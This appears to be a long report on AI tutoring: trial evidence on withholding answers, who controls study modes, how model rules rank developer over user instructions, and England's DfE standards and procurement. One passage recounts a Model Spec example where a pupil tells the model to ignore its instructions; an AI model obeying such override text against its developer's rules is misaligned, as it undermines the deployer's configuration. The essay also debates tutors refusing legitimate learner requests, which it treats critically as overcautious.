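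The low use of Khanmigo makes the evidence that withholding answers drives pupils away look stronger than it is. Oreopoulos and colleagues, who include one of the researchers from the Turkish trial, suggest that pupils there may have lost interest in GPT Tutor when they realised it wouldn't give answers. But Bastani and colleagues found that these pupils sent more messages per problem than those with GPT Base, and the number rose over the four sessions. They also spent 13 per cent more time with the tutor. Some of this extra use is unavoidable, since it takes more messages to get hints than to get an answer, but it is hard to reconcile with pupils giving up.

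The two settings may explain the difference. In Turkey, the practice counted towards pupils' grades, the problems were hard and the laptop offered nothing but the tutor, so pupils may have tolerated a tutor that withheld answers. In Tennessee, a pupil who got an exercise wrong could start it over or try another one without talking to Khanmigo, so such a tutor may have been easy to avoid.

The other part of this interpretation, that most of the gain came from practice, has better support. Pupils in Tennessee practised for about 30 minutes a week on average and rarely discussed maths with the tutor, so it had little chance to produce the gain. At about $15 per pupil per year, the programme may still be good value, but mainly as practice software.

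Oreopoulos and Low conclude, plausibly, that the main constraint is getting pupils to use the tutor, but that may not be enough. They cite a study by Carly Robinson and colleagues (2026) in which human tutors encouraged American primary-school pupils to use an AI literacy platform. The pupils used it more, but their reading scores did not rise. NUMI's pupils had little choice but to use their tutor, and even so its benefit a week later was small and uncertain.

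Students' prior knowledge may matter more than either interpretation suggests. Research on worked examples predicts that withholding answers will work for students who already know a lot but not for those who know little. Harvard students did well with an AI tutor and remedial pupils gained little from one, which is consistent with this prediction, but the two trials differ in nearly everything else. In the Tennessee trial, stronger and weaker pupils gained about the same amount, although the researchers could have missed any difference that wasn't large.

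None of these trials varies only whether the explanation or the question comes first. A trial that did would compare two tutors with the same model, problems and correct solutions, neither of which would solve the problem the pupil had to do. One would begin with a worked example of a similar problem, and the other with a guiding question. Both tutors would appear automatically, so that pupils' reluctance to ask for help couldn't affect the result. The researchers would measure what pupils knew beforehand and test them without the tutor some weeks later.

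The main difficulty is sample size. NUMI's result is based on roughly 1,600 pupils in each group and a single test question. With one question, a trial would need about 3,900 pupils in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 3.1 percentage points. A longer test would reduce that number considerably, but testing whether beginners and stronger pupils need different tutors would increase it.

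## How much choice does the learner keep?

Researchers can put a tutor on every pupil's screen in a trial, but outside trials pupils often decide whether to open it and can leave when it annoys them. How much choice pupils have depends on who sets the goal, who decides how much help the tutor gives, and who decides whether they get a tutor.

A product can give learners one of these kinds of control but not another. ChatGPT's study mode asks users what they want to learn, but its prompt forbids it to do their homework. Users can leave the mode in the middle of a conversation, so answers were "still readily available", as Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) pointed out on the day the mode was released. Khanmigo gives pupils less choice over what they study, because teachers assign the exercises. The tutor tries not to give the answer before a pupil has attempted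 the exercise, but pupils can ignore the tutor.

### Who holds the switch?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025, only the student controlled whether it was on. Leah Belsky told TechCrunch that OpenAI had no tool for parents or administrators to keep students in the mode, according to The Verge Today's *Openai chatgpt ai study mode answer*. Users could also turn off Anthropic's learning mode at any time, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*.

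OpenAI has since given other people some control. In July 2026, it let parents with accounts linked to a teenager's make the teenager's new chats start in study mode. In August, it launched a version for under-18s in which either the teenager or a parent can set study hours, when new chats start in study mode (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). In some workspaces on ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, an administrator can now require study mode, which removes the button for choosing it.

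By December 2026, control in the main products looked like this:

| Product | What the student can do | What other people can do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for adults | Turn study mode on or off | Nothing, on a personal account |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Choose study mode, or schedule it | A linked parent can make new chats start in it, always or at set hours |
| ChatGPT Edu | Turn study mode on or off, unless the institution requires it | In some workspaces, an administrator can require it |
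| Claude | Turn learning mode on or off | A university can limit the features in its students' accounts |
| Gemini in Google Classroom | Use it if the school allows it | An administrator can turn it on or off |
| Khanmigo in schools | Respond to it or ignore it | Teachers assign the exercises |

Administrators control different things in each product. A ChatGPT Edu administrator can choose how the chatbot teaches. The switch described in Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* controls only whether pupils and teachers have the assistant. It is on by default for all ages, a setting Google began rolling out in August (Google, 2026). For Claude, Anthropic's *Who owns and manages your Claude for Education account* says the university chooses the features.

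A teenager can easily get round a parent's setting. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that the setting applies to new chats, but not to projects or GPTs (customised versions of the chatbot), so a teenager could continue an old chat or open a project. They can also unlink the accounts, though the parent will be told. The help page doesn't say whether a teenager can remove study mode once a chat has started. Even the requirement in ChatGPT Edu exempts GPTs and projects, and no OpenAI setting affects another company's chatbot.

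These controls make it harder to switch from tutoring to ordinary answers, as England's government now wants, but they don't prevent it. The extra effort may still help a pupil who would otherwise copy an answer on impulse. But OpenAI leaves both study settings off by default, so many teenagers will start each chat with the ordinary chatbot.

ChatGPT for Teens can also show a homework reminder and direct teenagers to study mode if it detects that they seem to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, uses weaker wording and says that reminders "may suggest" the mode. A suggestion leaves the decision with the pupil, but the system still infers the pupil's goal and might mistake someone checking finished work for someone avoiding it.

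OpenAI's head of youth and families, Lauren Jonas, said that randomised trials of study mode were showing "positive gains in performance" but declined to give figures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the gains lasted once students worked alone, or whether students in the trials could switch the mode off.

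### When the pupil and the system prompt disagree

A pupil using an AI tutor may ask for something that the system prompt forbids. The companies that train the models have published rules for this. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first version of its guidelines for how its models should behave, and one of the examples was a maths tutor.

In the example, a developer (a company or school that builds a product on the model) has told the model to give a 9th-grade pupil hints but never the full solution. The problem concerns a garden 3 metres longer than it is wide, with an area of 40 square metres. The pupil tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem step by step. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the model suggests solving it "together", says they need to turn the description into an equation, and asks if the pupil has any idea how. The wrong reply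 starts solving the problem by calling the width *w*.

The developer's instructions override the learner's because OpenAI ranks instructions by who gave them. Its own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. The ranking has nothing to do with learning, so if a homework company told the model to give full solutions at once and the pupil asked for a hint, the model would still follow the company's instruction.

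The preferred reply is friendly but a little evasive, because it doesn't mention that the full solution isn't available. A pupil who knew that could stop asking, or find a worked example in the textbook.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still described a "chain of command" that settles conflicts between instructions in favour of the one with more authority. The August changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance, and none alters this ranking. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

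Users can change most of the rest. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls many of its rules defaults, which users or developers can override because they won't suit everyone. In an ordinary chat, a student can ask for hints only and then cancel that request two minutes later. This gives the student complete control over the amount of help, but also makes it easy to abandon a resolution to work from hints.

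Anthropic's rules cover what a user might want later in more detail. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can then simply supply it. Claude should respond differently if the person has said they want to improve their skills, or if it can reasonably infer that relying on Claude isn't in their interest.

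For 3x + 5 = 20, this would mean giving the answer to someone who needs it for a spreadsheet and helping someone revising for an exam to work it out. But people don't always explain why they are asking, and a student with homework due in five minutes may endorse a shortcut tonight and regret it in the exam. The constitution warns Claude against paternalism and against assuming too much about what users "really" want. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the hard cases to the model's judgement.

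Claude also treats the user as an adult unless there are signs otherwise. Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s on its own Claude app, so children are supposed to reach Claude only through other companies' products. In those products, Claude should generally follow a restriction if there could be a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. A rule against giving answers would easily meet that standard. A child's tutor built on either company's model would therefore follow the tutor maker's rule over the child's request, although Anthropic adds that its order of trust is not strict.

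### Khan Academy stops waiting

For three years, Khanmigo let pupils decide whether to ask for help, and most didn't ask. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," Khan told Chalkbeat, in an interview included in WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared it to waiting at the back of a classroom for pupils to come to him, which some would do but most wouldn't.

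Khan Academy counted 108 million interactions between its AI tutor's launch in 2023 and spring 2026, averaging 269,000 per weekday in the 2025–26 school year. But an interaction can be as short as "idk", and most pupils with access didn't use the tutor.

Khan and DiCerbo give slightly different reasons for the low use. Khan says that AI doesn't necessarily motivate pupils or give them the knowledge they need to ask a question. DiCerbo said that a chatbot can respond only to what pupils type, and that "students aren't great at asking questions well."

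Kristen Musall teaches geometry at one of the first schools to adopt Khanmigo. Her pupils found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer, and she has stopped using it in class. Her superintendent, Peggy Buffington, thinks pupils have become much better at asking Khanmigo questions, and she likes that they can get homework help from it at night without being given the answer.

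Khan Academy decided to rebuild Khanmigo in January 2025 and tested the new version with about 5,100 students in five districts during the 2025–26 school year, according to Khan Academy's *Built in the Open*. The redesigned Khanmigo offers help unasked, gives gentle hints before a student attempts a problem, and can go through the student's work after a wrong answer and explain what happened.

The redesign lets pupils get a fuller explanation than before, provided they try first. It also makes the tutor harder to overlook, though Khan says that pupils "retain agency over whether they engage or not". Teachers choose the assignments, which pupils see in a queue with due dates. Juan Vila, the academic dean of a school that uses the new version, called it "the epitome of student agency" because students "feel they are in control of their learning". But pupils can feel in control without setting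 their own goals, and here they are mostly working through a list their teachers set.

A tutor that speaks first should help pupils who don't know what to ask, but it will do less for those who just want to finish, since they can dismiss the prompt or type "idk". The early evidence is limited. In the Tennessee trial, making the chat open automatically had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to it, though the full redesign changes more than how the chat opens. Khan Academy is measuring whether pupils can solve the next problem alone, which is a good test, but it reports "promising early findings" without numbers.

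Low use extends beyond Khanmigo and older pupils. In Carly Robinson and colleagues' study of an AI literacy platform, young children were supposed to spend two half-hour sessions a week with the tutor. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* reports that children working without a helper averaged about two minutes a week in an after-school programme and just over five in class. Those who did log on were more likely to be doing well already. If that is typical, an optional tutor mostly reaches the pupils who need it least. But the researchers don't know why the rest stayed away, and some teachers may have given them more useful work.

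### Asking for help is a skill

In 1981, the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall distinguished executive help-seeking, which is asking someone to solve a problem for you, from instrumental help-seeking, which is asking for just enough help to solve it yourself. A rule against giving answers blocks executive requests, but it doesn't help a pupil who never asks. It can also get in the way of instrumental requests, such as asking to see a similar equation solved.

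Pupils can learn to ask for help better, at least within one piece of software. Ido Roll, Vincent Aleven and colleagues added a program to the geometry Cognitive Tutor that commented on how pupils used the tutor's hints, for example when they rushed through them. In results published in 2011, pupils used help better, and the improvement lasted through the following month, after the comments had stopped. But they didn't learn more geometry, so teaching this skill isn't a quick way to raise scores.

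The usual psychological argument for giving learners choice comes from Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that people are better motivated when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. Autonomy here means acting willingly, for reasons one accepts, whereas Holec's autonomous learner sets the objectives and chooses the methods. A pupil who follows a teacher's plan because it makes sense to them is autonomous in Deci and Ryan's sense but not in Holec's, so Vila's remark about feeling in control may be more reasonable than it first seems.

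Choice seems to help motivation. Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson combined 41 studies in 2008 and found that choice increased people's interest, effort and performance. The effect on interest was larger for children than for adults, and larger when the choice made no difference to the teaching, such as picking the colour of a pen. This is convenient for a designer, who could let a pupil choose whether the next equation is about football or baking and still control the help, though this would be a gimmick if it were the only choice the pupil ever got.

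When a tutor has to refuse, how it refuses may matter. In 1994, Deci and colleagues gave people a boring task of watching for lights on a screen. People tended to spend more time on it voluntarily afterwards if the experimenter had given a reason for it, acknowledged that it was dull and avoided pressuring them. A tutor could similarly explain that it won't solve a problem because the exam will have one like it, acknowledge that this is annoying, and offer to show a similar one. This may not work as well coming from a chatbot, but it seems better than asking another cheerful question.

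### When to refuse a learner's request

In *The Problem With "Show Your Work"*, Austin (2026) writes that many students she has spoken to describe Socratic chatbots as slow, evasive and sometimes condescending, especially when they only need a direct answer. These are anecdotes, and Austin has her own framework for teaching with AI. But the experts who supervised LearnLM's chats with British pupils noticed the same impatience with questions, and much of their editing was meant to avoid provoking it.

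Austin also thinks that a tutor which asks all the questions decides for the student how to start and what to try next, so the student waits for the next prompt and learns "how to be led through thinking". This is a good objection to the idea that withholding answers protects a student's independence. A student who answers ten small questions has made fewer decisions than one who reads a worked example and then tackles a new problem alone.

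AI tutors have good reason to refuse to solve an assigned problem for a child who hasn't tried it. The teacher set it as practice, and the Turkish pupils who got answers from GPT Base learned less without noticing. Clark's experiments also suggest that learners often choose the wrong amount of guidance.

That case covers only a narrow set of requests. A child who asks for an explanation, a similar example or a check of finished work is asking for what teachers normally provide. A child who has understood and wants to stop may also be right. The tutor can check by setting 4x + 7 = 31 and letting them go if they solve it unaided, which takes less time than five more questions about the first equation. OpenAI's principles for under-18s, published in *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, include treating teenagers neither with condescension nor as adults. More questions after a correct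 answer can easily feel condescending.

Refusing may also lead the pupil to leave for an ordinary chatbot and get the full solution there. A worked example of a similar problem might keep them in the conversation, and a beginner would probably learn more from it.

Adults have a stronger claim to get what they ask for. Most of them aren't doing an assigned exercise, and the constitution rightly says Claude should treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". A nurse who asks how to convert a unit during a shift shouldn't have to discover the method. University students are a harder case because they are adults doing assigned work. A university can reasonably refuse to supply answers to its own assignments, but requiring study mode for every chat also affects students who just want a quick definition.

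The best reason for a tutor to override an adult learner's request is that the learner asked it to beforehand. Someone learning Python might tell a chatbot to give only hints, even if they later beg for the answer. If they do beg, ranking developers above users doesn't settle which instruction to follow, because both came from the same user. The chatbot would respect both requests by reminding the learner once of the first and then doing as they ask. Teenagers can make a similar commitment by setting study hours for themselves. It is quite different for a parent to set those hours, and a teenager can't change a schedule that a parent manages while their accounts are linked.

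If learners have to be taught to direct themselves, as Holec thought, then a tutor should give them more control as they get better at using it. ChatGPT's parental controls instead end when OpenAI identifies the user as 18, whether that person has spent the past year asking for hints or for answers.

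## What teaching methods do governments require of AI tutors?

England's Department for Education has written its own rules on when an AI tutor may give a pupil the answer. They are in *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards, much of which deals with filtering, security and privacy. An update on 19 January 2026 added a part on "cognitive development" that comes close to prescribing a teaching method.

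### Hints first, solutions after an attempt

The department expects products for pupils not to provide "final answers, full solutions, or complete worked examples by default". They should begin with hints or partial steps and gradually give more detail. Before explaining anything, they should get the pupil to try a first step, describe their understanding or answer a question about one part of the problem. They should give the full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt".

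These rules settle two of the five choices that an observer can check in a tutor's transcripts. The tutor must wait for the pupil's attempt before explaining and before giving the full solution. The department leaves open who sets the goal, who sets the order of topics and what counts as success. It doesn't ask tutors to help less as pupils improve, though both sides in the dispute over explicit instruction want that. It also sets the same sequence for a seven-year-old and a sixteen-year-old.

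Some products have other modes, such as a writing aid, where pupils can get full solutions more easily. The department wants "friction", or a teacher's approval, before a pupil can switch from the tutor to these modes. ChatGPT's study mode would not meet this rule on a personal account, because users can turn it off freely.

Products should also detect and report cognitive offloading, so that teachers can see how often pupils ask the system to think for them and how often it does. The department's examples include pasting text into an answer box, using a "complete this for me" option and clicking a button to reveal a worked example. A report would therefore not distinguish a pupil who studied every line of an example from one who copied an answer. In the Cognitive Tutor, pupils who paused over the final hint tended to learn more from it, so a count of clicks could mislead a teacher about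 who is working.

A less conspicuous rule, that developers should publish a child-development impact plan with "design hypotheses, outcome measures and review intervals", could be among the most useful. Anderson's group did something similar for the Cognitive Tutors. A company that took the rule seriously would have to explain why its tutor withholds answers and how it would find out if that was a mistake.

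### Guidance that could gain legal force

For now, these rules are only guidance, according to the standards' official page, *Generative AI* (2025). The page addresses them to developers and suppliers, and adds that schools may find them helpful when judging products. Several earlier parts of the standards list laws that a compliant product could help a school or company obey, such as data protection law, but the cognitive part lists none.

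The government's guidance on safeguarding children carries more weight. As Education Secretary, Bridget Phillipson (2026) told Parliament that all schools and colleges in England "must have regard to" it. In January 2026, the department changed its name for its AI product rules from "expectations" to "standards", as recorded by govdiff (2026), a site that tracks changes to government web pages. The new name sounds firmer, but the lists of rules still begin "We expect".

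On 10 November 2026, the Department for Education opened a consultation on a certification scheme for educational technology, which it would run. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that taking part may become a legal requirement if too few companies volunteer. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026).

Certification would focus on whether products meet safety requirements, and the department's product safety document includes its rules about hints and solutions. If the scheme adopts the whole document, a tutor that starts with a worked example could fail a safety check.

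Somebody would also have to test how the tutor behaves. In written evidence to MPs, the EDDS Institute argued that existing certification schemes rely heavily on companies' own documents, with little independent checking. A company can write on a form that its tutor asks for an attempt first, but checking whether the tutor still does so after a pupil has typed "I don't know" four times would require transcripts.

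The department has at least been looking for hard cases. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* describes a joint project to illustrate the standards with imagined products that comply, fail or raise questions of interpretation. People could submit examples between 14 September and 16 October 2026. A beginner who asks to see a similar equation solved would be a good hard case.

### What new teachers learn

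England's government gives human teachers different advice. In its 2024 Initial Teacher Training and Early Career Framework, the Department for Education tells new teachers that worked examples covering each step of a new process are likely to help pupils learn. It also tells them that novices need more structure, and that teachers should remove this support gradually as pupils become more expert. This is the explicit tradition's advice, and the experiments on worked examples support it.

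To compare the two documents, suppose a pupil new to algebra asks a tutor for help with 3x + 5 = 20.

| Tutor's first response | Do the product standards permit it? |
|---|---|
| Solves 3x + 5 = 20 in full | Not by default |
| Solves 2x + 3 = 11 in full as an example | Not by default, on the plainest reading |
| Asks what the pupil understands, then solves 2x + 3 = 11 except for the last step | Probably, as "partial steps" |
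| Asks which part of the equation to undo first | Yes |
| Offers a choice between a full solution and a hint | Only if the full solution stays locked until the pupil has tried |

The two documents conflict in the second row. A teacher who followed the framework might well start there. The standards list "complete worked examples" separately from "full solutions", which suggests the department meant to cover examples of other problems as well as the pupil's own.

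The words "by default" soften the rule, but how much depends on their meaning. They might describe a setting that a teacher can change, so that a class starting algebra gets examples first, or how the tutor should normally respond, with exceptions left to the developer. The department says exceptions "should only apply in specific cases", which fits the second reading better and makes the rule fairly strict.

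Its only example of an exception is "the review of prior knowledge". This is an odd choice, because beginners gain the most from worked examples. Taken literally, the exception allows a tutor to show a complete example to a pupil who is reviewing a familiar topic, but not to one who is new to it. A more generous reading is that a tutor may reteach an earlier skill that a pupil lacks. This would help a pupil who struggles with 3x + 5 = 20 because they struggle with x + 5 = 20, but not one who has the earlier skills and hasn't seen this kind of equation before.

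The best argument for compatibility is that the pupil also has a teacher. Kenney's *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* reports that Susan Acland-Hood, the department's most senior official, told MPs that AI tutoring was for "out-of-classroom things, such as homework support". A tutor that asks the pupil for an attempt could then provide practice after a teacher's explanation, as GPT Tutor did in Turkey.

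But the government doesn't plan to limit the tools to homework. Its page on the programme, *AI Classroom Tutors*, describes testing them "both inside and outside of the classroom". And pupils who missed the lesson or didn't follow it are among those who most need a tutor.

The conflict affects only beginners who are working on new material without a recent explanation. The department could remove most of it by limiting its ban on complete solutions to the problem the pupil has to solve. Until then, a careful developer can still help these beginners a good deal with partly completed examples, which the framework recommends.

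The department also doesn't define "genuine", so the model has to guess at a pupil's motives, as it does under Khan Academy's rule about effort. A pupil who writes "x = 7?" may be guessing to unlock the solution or may have tried hard and gone wrong. But the standards also limit questioning. In the part on emotional and social development, the department warns against "persistent questioning, unless there is a clear pedagogical purpose". A tutor that keeps asking about an equation after the pupil has solved it might break that rule.

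### Who shaped the rules?

The Department for Education's slide deck *Generative AI in Education* (2026) describes how officials wrote the standards. In 2024 they reviewed research, interviewed experts and met technology companies, including at a ministerial roundtable. In the second half of 2025 they did more interviews and another review, and more than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions in schools.

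Some companies were more closely involved. Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, says its chief executive and chief technology officer have worked with the department to develop and refine the rules since the first version came out. Phillipson named Microsoft, Pearson and the trade body BESA as partners in meeting the standards when she introduced the update in the *Education Secretary speech at Bett UK conference*. Consulting the people who build these products is sensible because they know what a model can reliably do, but they also have an interest in rules that their own products can satisfy.

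The pupils' contribution is easier to trace. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Tim Davies connects the cognitive rules to a "schools mode" that pupils had asked for in the discussions, and he calls their views a "powerful mandate" for the new rules. Davies works for Connected by Data, and the department used its report on those discussions, so he has some reason to emphasise the pupils' influence.

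These requirements mandate something like study mode, but not necessarily every line of the text. Davies describes the mode as helping students learn step by step, which a worked example also does. None of these accounts shows who added worked examples to the list of things a tutor should hold back, or why.

The department reviewed the research twice but cites no studies in the cognitive part of the standards. The Turkish trial supports the department's rule against solving the pupil's problem straight away, but it didn't test the effect of withholding an example of a similar problem.

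Better evidence is on the way. The Education Endowment Foundation, in *EEF launches three landmark studies*, describes three randomised trials planned for English secondary schools in spring and summer 2027:

- Year 9 pupils will use Gemini's Guided Learning mode for maths homework over six weeks, and researchers will compare them with pupils who get the usual homework support.
- Year 10 pupils will revise science with a guided chatbot, with a standard one or without AI, then take a test without help one to two weeks later.
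- Year 9 pupils will study biology with or without AI tools. Researchers will test what they remember about three weeks later and how well they judge when to rely on AI.

The second trial comes closest to testing the department's rule because it compares guided and standard versions of a chatbot. It could show whether guidance is better than ordinary answers, but not whether beginners do better with a hint or a worked example. The department wrote that it may change its list as evidence appears, and these results would be a reason to review it.

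### Eight Pioneers, six of them British

The government is also paying companies to develop tutors and to help it write a fuller standard. In January 2026, it announced that AI tutoring could support up to 450,000 disadvantaged children a year. The announcement, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, includes evidence that one-to-one tutoring advances a pupil's learning by around five months, but the government gave no comparable figure for AI tutors.

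A tender followed in April, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*. It was for companies that already had a product in use with secondary-age pupils. Each bidder needed three or four partner schools, at least three of them with an above-average share of pupils on free school meals. Bidders also had to have "strong pedagogical expertise, consistent with pedagogical approaches in England".

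The tender doesn't define those approaches. An English head teacher would probably think first of the clear explanations, modelling and guided practice in the training framework. But the press release that accompanied the tender, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, also requires every tool to meet the product safety standards, so a company could reasonably be unsure how its tool should handle worked examples.

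The officials were open to different kinds of product, such as a chatbot, a tool that gives feedback on pupils' work, a generator of practice questions or an adaptive tutoring system. The press release describes tools that identify where pupils "need more practice to master their lessons". This suggests some interest in mastery learning, but the release sets no standard that a pupil must reach before moving on.

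The contracts are for research, and schools would have to get the finished tutors through a separate process. The companies and their partner schools are supposed to design a "high-quality, all-encompassing standard" with the government. The government will own the standard and share it with other firms through an online reading room, while each company keeps the rights to its own prototype. This should produce a standard tested in classrooms, but it also gives eight companies a say in rules that their competitors may later have to follow.

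Press reports differ on how many companies won. Kenney listed eight winners in June 2026: Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything, Medly AI and Zero Gravity. A week later, Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* left out Google and Flint, because ministers were celebrating the six based in Britain. Pearson bid in partnership with Anthropic.

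The sums also agree once VAT is included. Each of the eight companies was due to receive £300,000, or £360,000 with VAT, which adds up to the £2.88 million that Kenney reported.

Google dropped out within weeks and PA Consulting replaced it, so the total is still eight. *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the government would not discuss the negotiations but said it moves to the next suitable supplier when it can't agree terms. Google did not explain its departure. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the technology department that had awarded the contracts, and it was unclear who would run the programme.

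Since September, most public news has been about certification, not the tutors. The Pioneers are due to report on the effects on pupils and teachers when the pilot ends, and the government hopes to offer successful tools nationally from 2027.

### A national test for tutors

The government's Incubator for AI is also working with hundreds of teachers on a benchmark for the models behind AI tutors. The teachers help write example classroom conversations and criteria for scoring a model's replies. *AI Classroom Tutors* says that the benchmark will cover teaching quality as well as safety, and that models will have to reach a minimum standard before anyone tries them in schools. The government doesn't currently intend the benchmark to guide schools' choice of products.

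The scoring criteria may shape tutors more than the product standards do, because developers can run a benchmark on every new version of a model. A model that shows a beginner a complete example will lose marks if the teachers score the conversation by the product standards, but it could do well if they score it as they would judge a trainee teacher. The government wants the benchmark "aligned to teaching standards", which suggests the second approach, though the phrase could cover almost anything a good teacher does.

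In August 2026 the department awarded a consultancy a separate £300,000 contract for school AI "benchmarks", according to Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026). These benchmarks are standards for how teachers should use AI, not a test for tutors.

### The objections so far

Most published criticism of the programme has been about its speed and oversight more than the order of hints and examples. The Tutors' Association complained to Kenney that teachers were helping to design the tools but nobody had guaranteed that an educator would be present when a child used one. Its president pointed out that one teacher could not read every conversation in a class. The association wanted smaller trials first and to take part in the work.

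Experts quoted in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) said research on AI tutoring was "in its infancy". In December, Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reported a study in which one AI tool struggled to give pupils good feedback. The study's researchers called the evidence for AI tutors "lacking".

Acland-Hood responded to such doubts by saying that the government had seen some promising results and would evaluate the products carefully. "If it does not work, we will not do it," she told MPs. That is a reasonable position for a pilot, but the government had already announced when the tools would reach schools.

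*Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) summarises a broader objection from the education researcher Ben Williamson. He argues that a national standard treats AI tutoring as something to test and then expand, when it may deserve "wider democratic deliberation" first. The discussions with pupils partly answer him, since they influenced the product standards. But those pupils were commenting on how AI products should behave, not on whether schools should have AI tutors at all, which a benchmark can't settle.

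### Three other governments

The New South Wales Department of Education, which runs the Australian state's public schools, has a similar tension between its chatbot and its advice to teachers. It built the chatbot, NSWEduChat, itself and began trials in 2024. The department said the chatbot would respond to pupils with guiding questions and would not give full answers or write their essays, but it expects its teachers to use explicit teaching.

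As in England, the two fit together well if a teacher has already explained the topic, but not if a pupil starts with the chatbot. New South Wales can fix the mismatch more easily because the department controls both the teaching policy and the chatbot's instructions, whereas England has to persuade dozens of companies.

Estonia began a national programme called AI Leap in September 2025. The state and private companies set up a foundation to run it, and OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Edu, starting with pupils in the 10th and 11th grades. The programme emphasises teacher training, and its organisers wanted pupils to use AI to think and not just to collect answers. Because this aim is general, much of the teaching method depends on how teachers use the chatbot and how OpenAI has configured it.

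South Korea's Ministry of Education focused more on the order of the work than on hints. It planned AI textbooks that would assess what each pupil knew and adjust the material accordingly. Slower learners would get more help with basic concepts, and faster ones harder tasks such as discussions and essays. Private publishers developed the books to the ministry's guidelines, and the government screened them before schools could use them.

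That gave the ministry more control over the design than England has over its tutors. The books, for subjects including maths and English, reached schools in March 2025, and schools could choose whether to adopt them in the first year. In August, the National Assembly changed their legal status from textbooks to supplementary material, which left the choice with schools.

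## Who decides when a school system buys an AI tutor?

England is running one national tender for AI tutors, but in the United States about 13,000 local school districts make most of these decisions. District staff usually choose a product, and the school board approves the larger contracts. Some states also buy tutors for their districts. The federal government has offered little guidance, according to Stateline's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026), and the superintendent of Allentown, Pennsylvania, complained that the responsibility falls "entirely back on the individual school district".

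### Writing the tender

A purchase can begin with a problem teachers have noticed. Sumner County, Tennessee, wanted to raise middle-school reading scores that had stopped improving. It tried Coursemojo, an AI literacy tool, for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, and kept it.

Bigger purchases may require a request for proposals (RFP), in which a public body describes what it needs and companies bid to supply it. *Partnering with a Provider*, a guide from the National Student Support Accelerator, a research centre at Stanford, explains that whether an RFP is required depends on the size of the programme and local rules, and that either the board or district staff may make the final decision.

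Washington State's education office published a request for proposals in 2024 for an online maths tutoring tool covering every middle and high school. OSPI's *RFP 2024-06 Math Tutoring Program* (2024) doesn't mention AI, but an AI tutoring company would have to answer a document like it. The state legislature had ordered the purchase and required the supplier to have already worked with five other states, which shut out most new companies. Officials then listed more than 90 features and questions, including 43 technical requirements such as encryption, yearly security audits and a response within 1.5 seconds to 95 per cent of requests.

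One question required bidders to "describe the theoretical framework that supports the product." A company could have answered with explicit instruction, constructivism or both. Bidders also had to supply videos of at least three lessons, so the evaluators could see some of the teaching. No question on the list covered whether the tool explains before pupils try a problem, or when it shows them the solution.

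The list did give the software priority over teachers in setting the order of work. The tool had to assign lessons automatically from pupils' test scores, but letting teachers customise the sequence was only "desired". Another desired feature was a choice of tutors to match each pupil's "learning style", although psychologists have found little evidence that matching lessons to learning styles helps.

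This vagueness about teaching is partly deliberate. Washington defines an RFP as a document for cases where "no specific method" has been chosen, so bidders propose the method. The drafting may also have been hurried. One item contains a stray page heading from a different tender, "SDE RFP 23-3700", and another requires training materials for "job seekers".

Buyers often look at each other's tenders. Government Technology magazine reports that Tonya Hodges, a senior buyer for a Utah district of 56,000 pupils, used to spend hours searching the internet for criteria, including those of other states and districts, and that AI now helps with the drafting. This saves time, but a question about teaching that is missing from one tender can easily be missing from tenders modelled on it.

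### Scoring the bids

New York City publishes how its committees score bids. Before the city's Panel for Educational Policy votes on a contract, it receives a summary of the competition. The agenda of the Panel for Educational Policy (2024) for one December meeting includes two sets of weights, for a high-school admissions test and for civil engineering:

| Criterion | Admissions test | Civil engineering |
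|---|---|---|
| The company's capacity to do the work | 35 | 35 |
| Its plan | 35 | 15 |
| Price | 15 | 25 |
| Demonstrated effectiveness | 15 | 25 |

The two purchases show where teaching method would fit in the scoring, though neither was for a tutor. If the city scored an AI tutor on these criteria, its teaching method would be one part of the plan, and the committee could make the plan worth more than a third of the marks or less than a sixth. Who sits on the committee matters as much as the weights. For the admissions test, the voting members came from the enrolment and assessment offices and from a programme that prepares pupils for the test. The curriculum and teaching divisions could advise but not vote.

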